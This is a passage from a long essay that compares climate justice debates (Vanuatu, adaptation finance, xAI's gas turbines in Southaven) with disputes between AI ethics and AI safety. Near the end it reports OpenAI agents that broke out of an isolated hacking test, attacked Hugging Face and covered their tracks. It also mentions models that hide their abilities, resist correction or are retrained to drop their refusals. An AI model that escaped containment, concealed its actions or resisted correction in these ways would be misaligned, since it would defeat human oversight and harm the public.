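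Courts may matter more than votes. Internazionale reports that judges have already cited the opinion, including in a ruling that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. Its effect on diplomacy is harder to see. Vanuatu insisted that the opinion must guide COP31 (PINA, *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31*, 2026), but the conference ended without its main political decision. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Many islanders would support that demand, so their interests don't fit neatly into the usual division between rich and poor countries.

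### Why survival language could express a claim of justice

When an island government talks about survival, it says whose existence is in danger, who is endangering it and what those responsible should do. Vanuatu may disappear because other countries burn fossil fuels, so those countries should burn less and pay. The language of existence makes the wrong seem graver without hiding who is responsible and who is harmed. The islanders also spoke for themselves, unlike Harris, who was speaking on other people's behalf when she asked what was existential for a prisoner's family, so it would be hard to accuse them of being unrepresentative of the people at risk.

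Tuvalu's situation complicates McLaughlin's argument that the main duties of climate justice don't depend on extinction. He is probably right about human extinction, and he acknowledges that others use "existential risk" for threats to a person, a community or a state. But for Tuvalu, losing the country is one of the ordinary harms that a fair limit on warming would have to prevent. A threat to existence can therefore help justify the main duties, provided it threatens a particular person, community or state.

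The 2023 statement on AI risk, by contrast, names nobody as responsible and proposes no remedy. The pause letter did call on AI labs to stop. But extinction would kill the labs' own staff along with everyone else, so no group is clearly the victim of another, and nobody would be left to compensate.

That difference is smaller than it looks. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are building systems that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. People in Malawi have no say in this and can expect little of the profit, yet they would face the full risk. Their government could object in much the same terms as Vanuatu, although it would have to ask for prevention instead of compensation. The court's reasoning offers a partial model, because the court held that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate, so even a state that has suffered no injury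 can demand that another stop a breach. However, the opinion covers only greenhouse gases, and the danger from AI is much more disputed than the danger from rising seas.

### Looking for an AI counterpart

Poorer countries' governments have rarely made that argument, but they haven't rejected talk of catastrophe either. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the 2023 AI Safety Summit declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. India organised its February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi around "people, planet and progress". The seven themes included safe and trusted AI, inclusion, and wider access to AI resources, but none was devoted to extinction. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy likewise concentrates on development.

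Diplomats write agendas and declarations to suit many governments, so these are weak evidence of what any one government believes. Still, the emphasis has an obvious explanation, because most island states had no oil industry to lose when they asked others to burn less fossil fuel, while many poorer countries want more AI and fear being left without it. A minister trying to attract investment in data centres will hesitate to describe AI as a threat to everyone's life.

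People whom AI has already harmed rarely talk about extinction, perhaps because they don't need to. In May 2024, 97 Kenyan workers who had labelled data and moderated content for American technology companies wrote to President Biden that their working conditions amounted to "modern day slavery". They named the companies and asked for a remedy, better treatment and respect for labour law.

Hollywood actors came closer to the islanders' way of speaking. During its 2023 strike, the union SAG-AFTRA called AI an existential threat to creative professions. Studios might replace performers with digital copies, and the remedy was a contract. The union used the word "existential" more loosely than Vanuatu did, since the threat was to careers rather than to a country. But the union won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas within months, while the islands waited three decades for a fund.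 The actors could stop work until the studios agreed, whereas Vanuatu has no comparable leverage over the countries that emit the most.

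## The old objection that adaptation distracts from cutting emissions

AI ethics researchers say that worry about a distant danger takes attention away from people AI is harming now. In the 1990s, many climate advocates made nearly the opposite complaint. They resisted talk of adaptation, meaning protection from the effects of warming, because they feared it would weaken the will to cut emissions.

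### The taboo on adaptation

Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in 1992 that adaptation was a "kind of laziness" and showed an arrogant faith that people could react in time. Larson's *The Adaptation Generation* reports that he also worried that talk of it might sound like a "soothing message of reassurance". In a 2007 *Nature* commentary, *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues quote a comparison between advocates' distaste for adaptation and the religious right's distaste for sex education. Both groups thought that preparing people for the consequences of bad behaviour would encourage it.

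Economists call the risk that adaptation will weaken efforts to cut emissions moral hazard. Someone with insurance against theft may stop locking the door, and a country with good sea walls may feel less need to give up coal. Advocates of emission cuts also distrusted people who raised adaptation, because an opponent of cuts could sound responsible by praising flood defences and then vote against both. *Adaptation Is Not A "Trap"* (Kloor, 2009) reports that the climate blogger Joe Romm and many others still regarded talk of adaptation as a bait-and-switch tactic in 2009.

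### How the objection lost ground

By then the taboo was already weakening. Past emissions had made some further warming unavoidable, and Pielke and colleagues pointed out that even successful cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate. Populations were also growing quickly along coasts and in dry regions, so storms and droughts would hurt more people whatever happened to emissions. The objection became harder to defend as the people most at risk began to ask for help. In 2002, developing countries put forward the Delhi Declaration, which called for more attention to adaptation in the UN climate talks.

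Pielke and his co-authors then made the same charge of distraction against advocates of emission cuts. Officials in the Philippines had started planning for the sea to rise by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, but they paid little attention to groundwater pumping, which was making the land sink by several centimetres a year or more. The commentary also cites a projection in which the number of people at risk from malaria doubles by 2080 without any climate change, while climate change adds at most 7 percent to the risk. In both cases, campaigners who talked only about emissions drew attention away from the main cause of the harm.

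These examples suit the argument unusually well. Tuvalu can't solve its problem by regulating wells, and the sea now rises faster than in 2007. But the four researchers wanted adaptation to have institutions and investment at least equal to those for mitigation, and they weren't arguing against emission cuts.

Cutting emissions and adapting to climate change also needed different kinds of funding. Cutting a tonne of emissions anywhere benefits everyone, while a sea wall protects only the people behind it, and the UN system was designed to pay for global benefits. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, traces part of the bias against adaptation to the UN climate convention, which defines climate change as only the change that people cause. Suppose a town needs a wall three metres high against today's storms and another half metre because of man-made warming. Under the convention's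 definition, only the top half metre is adaptation to climate change, and it is useless without the three metres below.

Gore eventually changed his mind. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told The Economist, in a remark Pielke reprinted in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. Gore's stated reason was that poor countries are vulnerable and need help. That is a reason to pay for adaptation even if it subtracts from prevention, so it doesn't settle whether his original fear was correct.

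### Whether one remedy weakens support for another

Researchers have since tested the fear by giving randomly chosen people information about one remedy and then asking them about emission cuts. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, ran two such experiments. In the first, participants read one version of a news article, which presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than other moderates did, perhaps because the article made the danger seem more real. The second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither experiment found any sign that learning about adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

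In a 2014 experiment in Britain, 800 people read about either adaptation or mitigation. The two groups did not differ overall on any of six measures, including support for climate policies and willingness to cut their own emissions. Among people who were initially less concerned about the climate, those who read about adaptation supported mitigation more than those who read about mitigation. The experiment had no control group that read neither text, so it can't show how either text compares with no text.

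Adaptation may also appeal to people who are put off by mitigation. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) found that Republicans support adaptation more than cutting emissions. A campaigner could see this as a way to interest them in climate change, though Romm would presumably have expected adaptation to become an excuse for not cutting emissions.

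Solar geoengineering is a harder test, because it sounds much more like a replacement for emission cuts. It means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Even so, *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans who learned about it were more likely to support a national carbon tax. One explanation is that people conclude the problem must be serious if scientists are considering such a drastic measure.

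Later studies mostly found no effect in either direction:

- Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 Americans a chance to donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and to click on climate petitions. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect on what they did or on the policies they supported. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a large effect, and the results favoured the absence of one.
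- Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured support for an environmental charity. Mentioning geoengineering or carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide back out of the air) made little difference unless the messenger or the wording was extreme.
- Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, divided 2,509 Americans into four groups, who read about geoengineering, about cutting emissions, about both or about neither. Reading about both raised support for emission policies by 0.053 standard deviations compared with reading about neither, a tiny difference that could easily be chance.

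Antoan and colleagues also criticise the carbon tax experiment because its main analysis adjusted for answers that participants gave after reading about geoengineering, which can bias the result. They cite a 2019 experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which a very optimistic description of geoengineering, suggesting that people wouldn't have to do much more, lowered support for emission cuts. A more moderate description did not. A 2017 experiment by Campbell-Arvai and colleagues suggested that learning about carbon removal can also lower support, by making climate change seem less threatening. Moral hazard therefore seems to depend on somebody overselling the remedy, and companies that profit from fossil fuels have a reason to oversell it.

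Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiment with Christine Merk, said in *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024) that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, shows how geoengineering could displace other climate remedies without any change in public opinion. The government in the model sets the best carbon tax it can. Geoengineering keeps temperatures down, so the best tax is lower, emissions rise, fossil fuels become more valuable and the move to green energy slows. In the baseline case, geoengineering also delays research on carbon removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today. If geoengineering might suddenly stop, removal research becomes more attractive, because only removal gets rid of the accumulated carbon.

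Governments seldom set carbon taxes by such a calculation, so the model is evidence about incentives and doesn't show how much displacement will occur. It does point to a gap in the experiments, which is how governments respond. As with Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI, researchers have found little displacement in what people think but know much less about displacement in what governments do.

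### Separate goals

Governments settled the dispute by giving mitigation and adaptation separate places in the negotiations. At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, they agreed that adaptation must have the same priority as mitigation. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set a separate goal for each. The mitigation goal is to limit warming, and it includes the 1.5°C aim that small islands fought for. Countries submit national plans for cutting emissions. The adaptation goal is to strengthen people's ability to cope with climate change and make them less vulnerable to it. The agreement covers loss and damage in a separate article.

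Adaptation is harder to measure than mitigation because it has no single unit comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide. At COP30, the 2025 conference in Belém, negotiators adopted 59 indicators across seven sectors, including water, agriculture and health, according to the World Resources Institute. Eco-Business' *Global climate talks end with adaptation disagreements and no fossil fuel pledge* reports that Sierra Leone had called a draft of the adaptation goal "unclear, unmeasurable, and in many cases, unusable".

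At COP31, the separate tracks proved useful. The overall pact collapsed in a dispute over fossil fuels, and talks on the mitigation work programme also failed. But governments adopted decisions on the adaptation goal, national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund, a small UN fund for projects in developing countries. Chatterjee and Kung consider these decisions weak, but poor countries got them without having to wait for the fossil fuel dispute to end.

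### Too little money

Carbon Brief's *Why COP30s tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems* (2025) gives the finance targets, and Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest estimates.

| International public finance for adaptation in developing countries | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 2019 | $18.8 billion |
| Provided in 2024 | $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion |
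| Target for 2025 (double the baseline) | about $40 billion |
| Target for 2035 (triple) | $85 billion to $120 billion |
| Estimated need by 2035 | about $305 billion |

The 2024 total was only about $1 billion higher than the 2023 total and equals roughly a tenth of the estimated need. The doubling target for 2025 is still within reach, because development banks probably increased their spending that year. Governments haven't agreed on the baseline for the tripling target. Tripling $40 billion would give $120 billion, but tripling the low estimate for 2024 would give only about $85 billion. Even $120 billion would cover only 29 percent of the need, because inflation will have reduced its value by about a quarter by 2035. COP31 ended without a decision on a proposed $120 billion target, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

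The poorest countries had asked for at least $120 billion by 2030, all of it in grants because a sea wall earns no income to repay a loan. COP30 moved the date to 2035 and, Eco-Business reports, included no commitment that the money would come on top of the $300 billion a year that developed countries had already promised to raise for climate action in general. A donor could therefore meet the separate adaptation target by moving money out of mitigation.

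### The nearest match in AI

Adaptation and AI ethics both deal with harm that people already suffer, while mitigation and AI safety deal with worse harm that might still be avoidable. But the moral hazard objection to adaptation does not carry over to AI ethics, because moral hazard requires a remedy that makes the original danger less harmful. Sea walls reduce the damage from warming, but removing bias from hiring software does not reduce the damage from an AI system that escapes human control. Fixing the software therefore gives legislators no reason to worry less about extinction.

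The two AI causes are also less closely connected than mitigation and adaptation. When mitigation fails, the need for adaptation grows with every fraction of a degree, but if control over superhuman AI failed completely, fair hiring would matter little by comparison. The climate experiments therefore don't show whether the two AI camps displace each other by competing for money and staff. They do show that a plausible claim about distraction can be mostly wrong, at least as a description of public opinion.

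Both AI camps also do work that resembles mitigation and work that resembles adaptation, but compensation has a counterpart only for present harm:

| Climate task | Counterpart for present AI harm | Counterpart for extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation: removing the cause | Banning police use of face recognition | Limiting the training of more powerful systems |
| Adaptation: limiting the damage | Requiring other evidence before an arrest | Protecting power grids and laboratories from misuse of AI |
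| Loss and damage: compensation | Paying someone whom police wrongly jailed | None, since nobody would survive to be paid |

An AI ethics researcher would have good reason to object to the label "adaptation". A city can stop using face recognition immediately, but the label implies that biased policing is unavoidable, like warming that past emissions have already caused, and that people can only soften its effects.

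The analogy is closer on who benefits. A rule that police need other evidence before an arrest protects people in one city, just as a sea wall protects one town. Preventing extinction benefits everyone, as an emission cut does. If a funder ranks proposals by their benefit to humanity as a whole, the local measure will almost always lose, even if the funder has nothing against it. UN climate funding had the same bias in the 1990s.

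### Whether separate budgets do more than mutual respect

The AI camps may need separate institutions with protected budgets more than they need appeals to respect each other's work. Climate policy partly supports this idea, because respect alone has achieved little there. Governments promised adaptation and mitigation equal priority in Cancún and a "balance" between finance for the two in Paris, yet Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation* shows that mitigation still receives more.

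A separate institution isn't enough either. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31's Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* reports that the fund attracted just $50.2 million in new pledges at COP31. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that developing countries will keep their majority on the fund's 17-member board, so they can decide how to spend the money but not how much the fund receives. All the multilateral climate funds together provided nearly $920 million for adaptation in 2024, according to the Mail & Guardian. That is about 3 percent of the year's total.

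The Adaptation Fund once had a protected income, a 2 percent levy on carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol. The price of those credits collapsed around 2012, and the fund lost most of that income. The Green Climate Fund, which is much larger, aims to divide its support equally between mitigation and adaptation. This protects adaptation's share of the fund but doesn't require governments to contribute more. No one has tried a protected budget large enough to meet the need, so climate policy offers no evidence of how well one would work.

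Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on AI oversight and reserves $40 million for present harms, such as those from face recognition, and $40 million for catastrophic risk. After an alarming statement about extinction, ministers could move at most the remaining $20 million. Work on present harms would keep its $40 million unless the whole budget were cut. But if one danger suddenly became much more serious, ministers still couldn't move more than $20 million to address it.

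Somebody would also have to defend the reserved share every year. Developing countries can do this for adaptation because UN climate decisions need their consent, but a man whom police jailed because of a faulty match has no say when ministers set the budget.

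## Air pollution and data centres as sources of both present and future harm

A government would have less need to reserve money for present harm if one measure could reduce both present and future harm. This is possible only if the two harms share a cause that the measure can act on. In climate policy they usually do, because burning fossil fuels kills people through air pollution now and warms the planet later. The case for a shared cause is weaker in AI. Data centres are relevant to both climate and AI, because the gas turbines that power some of them pollute nearby neighbourhoods, add to warming and help companies train more capable models.

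### Fossil fuels

Burning coal, oil and gas releases fine particles and gases that cause heart disease, strokes and lung cancer when people breathe them for years. Recent estimates of the toll range from about 1 million deaths a year (Erin McDuffie and colleagues, 2021) to nearly 9 million (Karn Vohra and colleagues, 2021). Jos Lelieveld and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2023) estimated 5.1 million, and the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, estimated 2.5 million for 2022. The researchers disagree mainly about how steeply the risk of death rises with exposure, and they count different causes of death. Even the lowest annual estimate is about 600 times the death toll of the 2022 floods in Pakistan.

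According to the World Health Organization, nearly nine in ten deaths from outdoor air pollution occur in low- and middle-income countries. That is close to their share of the world's population, which is more than eight in ten. The inequality can be clearer within a country. Christopher Tessum and colleagues (2019) compared the fine-particle pollution that Americans breathe with the pollution that their purchases cause. Black Americans breathed 56 percent more than their purchases caused, and white Americans breathed 17 percent less.

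Unlike the climate benefits, the health benefits of burning less fuel come within a few years and go mostly to the country that acts. A government that cares little about the climate in 2100 may therefore still close a coal plant to protect its own voters' health. Markandya and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the health benefits of meeting the Paris temperature goals would be worth 1.4 to 2.45 times the cost of cutting emissions.

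But a remedy for present harm may not reduce future harm, even when both come from the same source. Filters on a coal plant remove most of the sulphur and soot but none of the carbon dioxide. Between 2010 and 2017, China cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by about 62 percent, largely by cleaning up power stations and factories, while its carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 16 percent. Some remedies for present harm require more fossil fuel. Smoke from wood, dung and charcoal fires in homes kills roughly 3 million people a year, and governments often respond by helping poor families switch to bottled gas.

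Ship fuel is the clearest case of a conflict between reducing present harm and reducing future harm. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent, and sulphur pollution from ships fell by roughly 80 percent. Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues had estimated in 2018 that the new limit would prevent more than 100,000 premature deaths a year. But sulphate particles also reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so the dirty fuel had been cooling the planet. Tianle Yuan and colleagues (2024) think losing this effect could add about 0.16°C of warming within a decade. Other modellers put the added warming closer to 0.05°C.

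Closing a coal plant removes some cooling sulphate, but the saving in carbon dioxide eventually outweighs the lost cooling. Ships that cut their sulphur emissions also lost some of this cooling, but they kept burning oil, so they had no such saving to offset it. Few people would put the sulphur back, since the pollution would kill people every year and mask only a small part of the warming.

### Whether AI harms share a cause

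The argument for a common cause in AI starts from how companies build and sell the technology. Nobody can tell from a large model's parameters why it rejected a job applicant. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that a model that behaves well in tests will keep doing so. A company that faces no outside inspection can hide either problem. Competition gives it a reason to release systems before it has finished testing them, and a few companies make most of these decisions. An inspector with real powers might therefore catch both biased systems and uncontrollable ones.

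Microsoft hastily released its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened users, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges. The threats were empty, but an AI ethics researcher could object that Microsoft had tested an unfinished product on the public, and an AI safety researcher could object that it had not foreseen how its system would behave. More testing before release would have addressed both objections.

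Sometimes the common cause of present and future harm is a technical mistake. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. AI safety researchers fear the same mistake in a much more capable system that pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want and resists correction. Such a system would be much harder to fix than the health program, for which Obermeyer's team could simply suggest and test a better measure.

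Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that present harms could add up to a catastrophe. The paper distinguishes decisive existential risks, which are single overwhelming events such as a superintelligent system seizing control, from accumulative ones, which build up from smaller harms, including manipulation, weak computer security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each harm weakens the institutions that would normally contain the others. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack, causes a collapse from which people never recover.

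If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on surveillance or manipulation is also work on existential risk, and the priority claim is weaker because the two camps are no longer ranking separate dangers. But the collapse must be permanent to count as existential, and societies have recovered from plagues and world wars. The argument also gives longtermists a reason to care about present harms only when those harms weaken institutions, so it covers faked election videos more readily than the jailing of Alain Vizcay Osorio.

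A perfectly fair lending model is a counterexample to the common-cause argument. It would treat applicants of every race alike when they are equally likely to repay, which could spare thousands of families an unjust refusal. But like unbiased hiring software, it would not help keep some other system under human control. Conversely, a company could have complete control over a superhuman system and use it to discriminate.

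Making the lending model fair is like fitting a filter to a coal plant. Requiring outside inspection of all powerful AI systems acts closer to the source, but only if the inspectors know how to look for both present and future harm. An auditor who can compare loan approvals across racial groups may not know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The two concerns can also conflict, as they do over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Open release brings the gains in transparency and competition that Richards and colleagues had in mind, and it also lets a clinic in Malawi adapt a model to the local language and run it without sending patients' records abroad. It troubles people worried about catastrophe because a developer can never recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to drop its refusals, including a refusal to help make a biological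 weapon.

The two camps don't divide neatly over open release. Open image generators have made it easier to produce fake explicit photographs of real women, the kind of abuse Harris described in London, while many safety researchers rely on open models for their experiments. Better engineering could also reduce the conflict. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material on biological threats from a model's training data, and the model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach it that material. It could still use dangerous information included in a question, so the method reduces the risks of open release but doesn't eliminate them.

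### The turbines at Southaven

Data centres are a more physical example for the common-cause argument. Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, which is dated about two weeks after he incorporated xAI. The company opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in 2024, a few miles from the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. It ran gas turbines there without first applying for a permit, and officials said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days, according to Fortune (2025).

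At its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI used the same approach on a larger scale. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable, so it brought in turbines on trailers, Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. It put most of them just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no air permit, because the turbines were mobile and would stay for less than 12 months. The company started with 18 that August and kept adding more without notifying the state in advance, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. By July 2026 there were 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough to supply more than 1.4 million homes.

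#### Who lives nearby

The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Taylor Logsdon, who lives in a mixed-income neighbourhood near the site, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that Krystal Polk, who has asthma, emptied the house across the street that had been in her family for generations and gave up on retiring there.

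Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reports that on the Mississippi side, about 46 percent of people within five miles of the turbines are Black, compared with 33 percent in the county as a whole. On the Tennessee side, the figures are about 94 and 52 percent. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026), which summarises the investigation, adds that asthma rates are above the county level in 27 of the 28 census tracts in that area. The asthma figures don't show that the turbines made anyone ill, since the plant had been running for less than a year, but people who already have lung disease are more vulnerable to smog.

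The authority claim is also unusually literal here, because Tennesseans who breathe the exhaust have no standing in Mississippi's permit process. The state's permit board voted in March 2026 to allow 41 permanent turbines at the site, at a meeting held on an election day nearly three hours from Southaven. xAI said the permit would provide "the power needed for the next era of AI innovation in America", according to the Mississippi Free Press.

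#### Emissions

A plant generally needs a federal air permit if it could emit more than 100 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, written by lawyers who are suing xAI, estimates that 27 of the temporary turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons, along with 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Reuters used manufacturers' specifications to calculate that 30 turbines running at 80 percent of capacity could emit close to 2,500 tons. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged figure of over 5,000 tons, presumably for more turbines. The first two figures are estimates of potential emissions, and actual emissions may have been lower.

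The permanent turbines should pollute the local air less than the 27 temporary ones. The permit application lists potential emissions of about 1,300 tons of air pollutants a year for the 1.2-gigawatt plant. That is less than the nitrogen oxides alone from the temporary turbines, which have well under half the capacity. But the permanent turbines could also emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, several times as much as Vanuatu emits.

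A study cited by the NAACP (2026) estimates the health damage at $30 million to $44 million a year. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued the climate damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190, which would make the damage from 6 million tons about $1 billion a year. On these figures, the climate damage is more than twenty times the health damage, though economists dispute the price of carbon, and both calculations assume that the turbines run about as much as the permit allows. Comparing only the dollar totals would make carbon dioxide the main concern, but would hide that people near the plant bear most of the health damage, while the climate damage is spread across the world.

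#### The lawsuit

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation in the United States, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It asked a federal court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties. The EPA had said in January that temporary turbines needed permits if they exceeded the emissions thresholds. Mississippi's regulator maintained that the EPA's statement did not affect its exemption, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

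In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. On 19 October the court refused the department's request to end the case, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but held that they were not mobile sources under federal rules.

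The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not shut down any turbines. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that Mississippi's regulator responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. Under a July agreement with the state, the company must remove most of the temporary turbines by April 2027 and the last by 14 July. Thirteen may stay past their original 12-month limit because the permanent turbines are late. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that this allows another year of illegal pollution. *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that the company had removed 11 by the end of August.

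The NAACP and other groups separately appealed against the permit for the permanent turbines, partly because the state had not required offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other nearby sources. The Memphis area already fails federal smog standards. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the board upheld the permit in November after a two-day hearing. Musk had recently announced two more data centres for the site, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026).

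Fines alone are unlikely to change xAI's plans. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so the 495 megawatts in the NAACP's complaint could support $5 billion to $6 billion of annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted all 27 turbines separately for a full year, the penalty would be about $1.2 billion. xAI also faces up to $6.1 million in fines for starting construction without water permits, less than half a day's revenue by the same estimate. Cleanview's figure is for revenue, not profit, and xAI may earn less than other companies, but a court order to switch off turbines would cost it more than most fines.

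### Electricity and computing power

Southaven is an extreme case of a general problem. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. In November 2026, the agency projected that this would rise to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. If Southaven's 69 turbines had run all year at 80 percent of capacity, they would have produced about 12.4 terawatt-hours, or 2.6 percent of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Data centres use 4 to 5 percent of US electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute expects that share to reach 9 to 17 percent by 2030.

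Data centres are still a minor cause of warming. The International Energy Agency calculated in 2025 that emissions from their electricity would stay below 1.5 percent of the energy sector's total through 2035, even with very fast growth. Some critics nevertheless regard AI's energy use as the real existential threat. Much smaller emissions can still cause severe local harm, because a company can put a whole power plant beside one neighbourhood.

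The common-cause argument is most plausible here, because training frontier models takes enormous amounts of electricity. Limiting the computing power companies may use for training would slow the development of more dangerous systems and reduce demand for turbines. Even an ordinary air permit might do a little of both, since xAI would probably have trained its models more slowly if it had waited for one. The Justice Department raised nearly the same point as an objection, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation.

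But the people of Southaven and Memphis need cleaner air and less noise, and xAI could provide both without slowing Grok's training by getting its power from distant solar farms and batteries. That would cut its carbon emissions too. Delaying one company might also just give its rivals time to catch up. To serve AI safety advocates' purposes, the limit would have to cover every leading developer, however clean its electricity, and become stricter over time, because better chips and algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same amount of power.

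## The AI extinction warnings of September 2026

The 2023 letters warned about systems that nobody had yet built. By September 2026, some researchers at the leading companies were saying that AI might kill everyone within ten years, and the leaders of four of the largest developers agreed that progress should slow down. Critics again answered that these warnings distract from present harm. But they can no longer object that the danger matters only to those who give moral weight to trillions of future people, because a danger that could arrive within ten years threatens people alive now.

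### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

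Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems' aims match what people want), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI covered a whole century and included catastrophes short of extinction. Hubinger added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he considered current models low-risk, so his figure was mostly about future systems. Other researchers, including some still working at Anthropic or OpenAI, also spoke up.

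On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI and that, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in an isolated environment, but they broke out, got onto the internet and worked together. Phillips (2026) adds in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that they tried to cover their tracks.

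The near-term danger Amodei described fell well short of extinction. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He did not want companies to stop training models.

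Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) reports that President Trump, however, dismissed anti-AI rhetoric as "sick".

### Lennard on distraction

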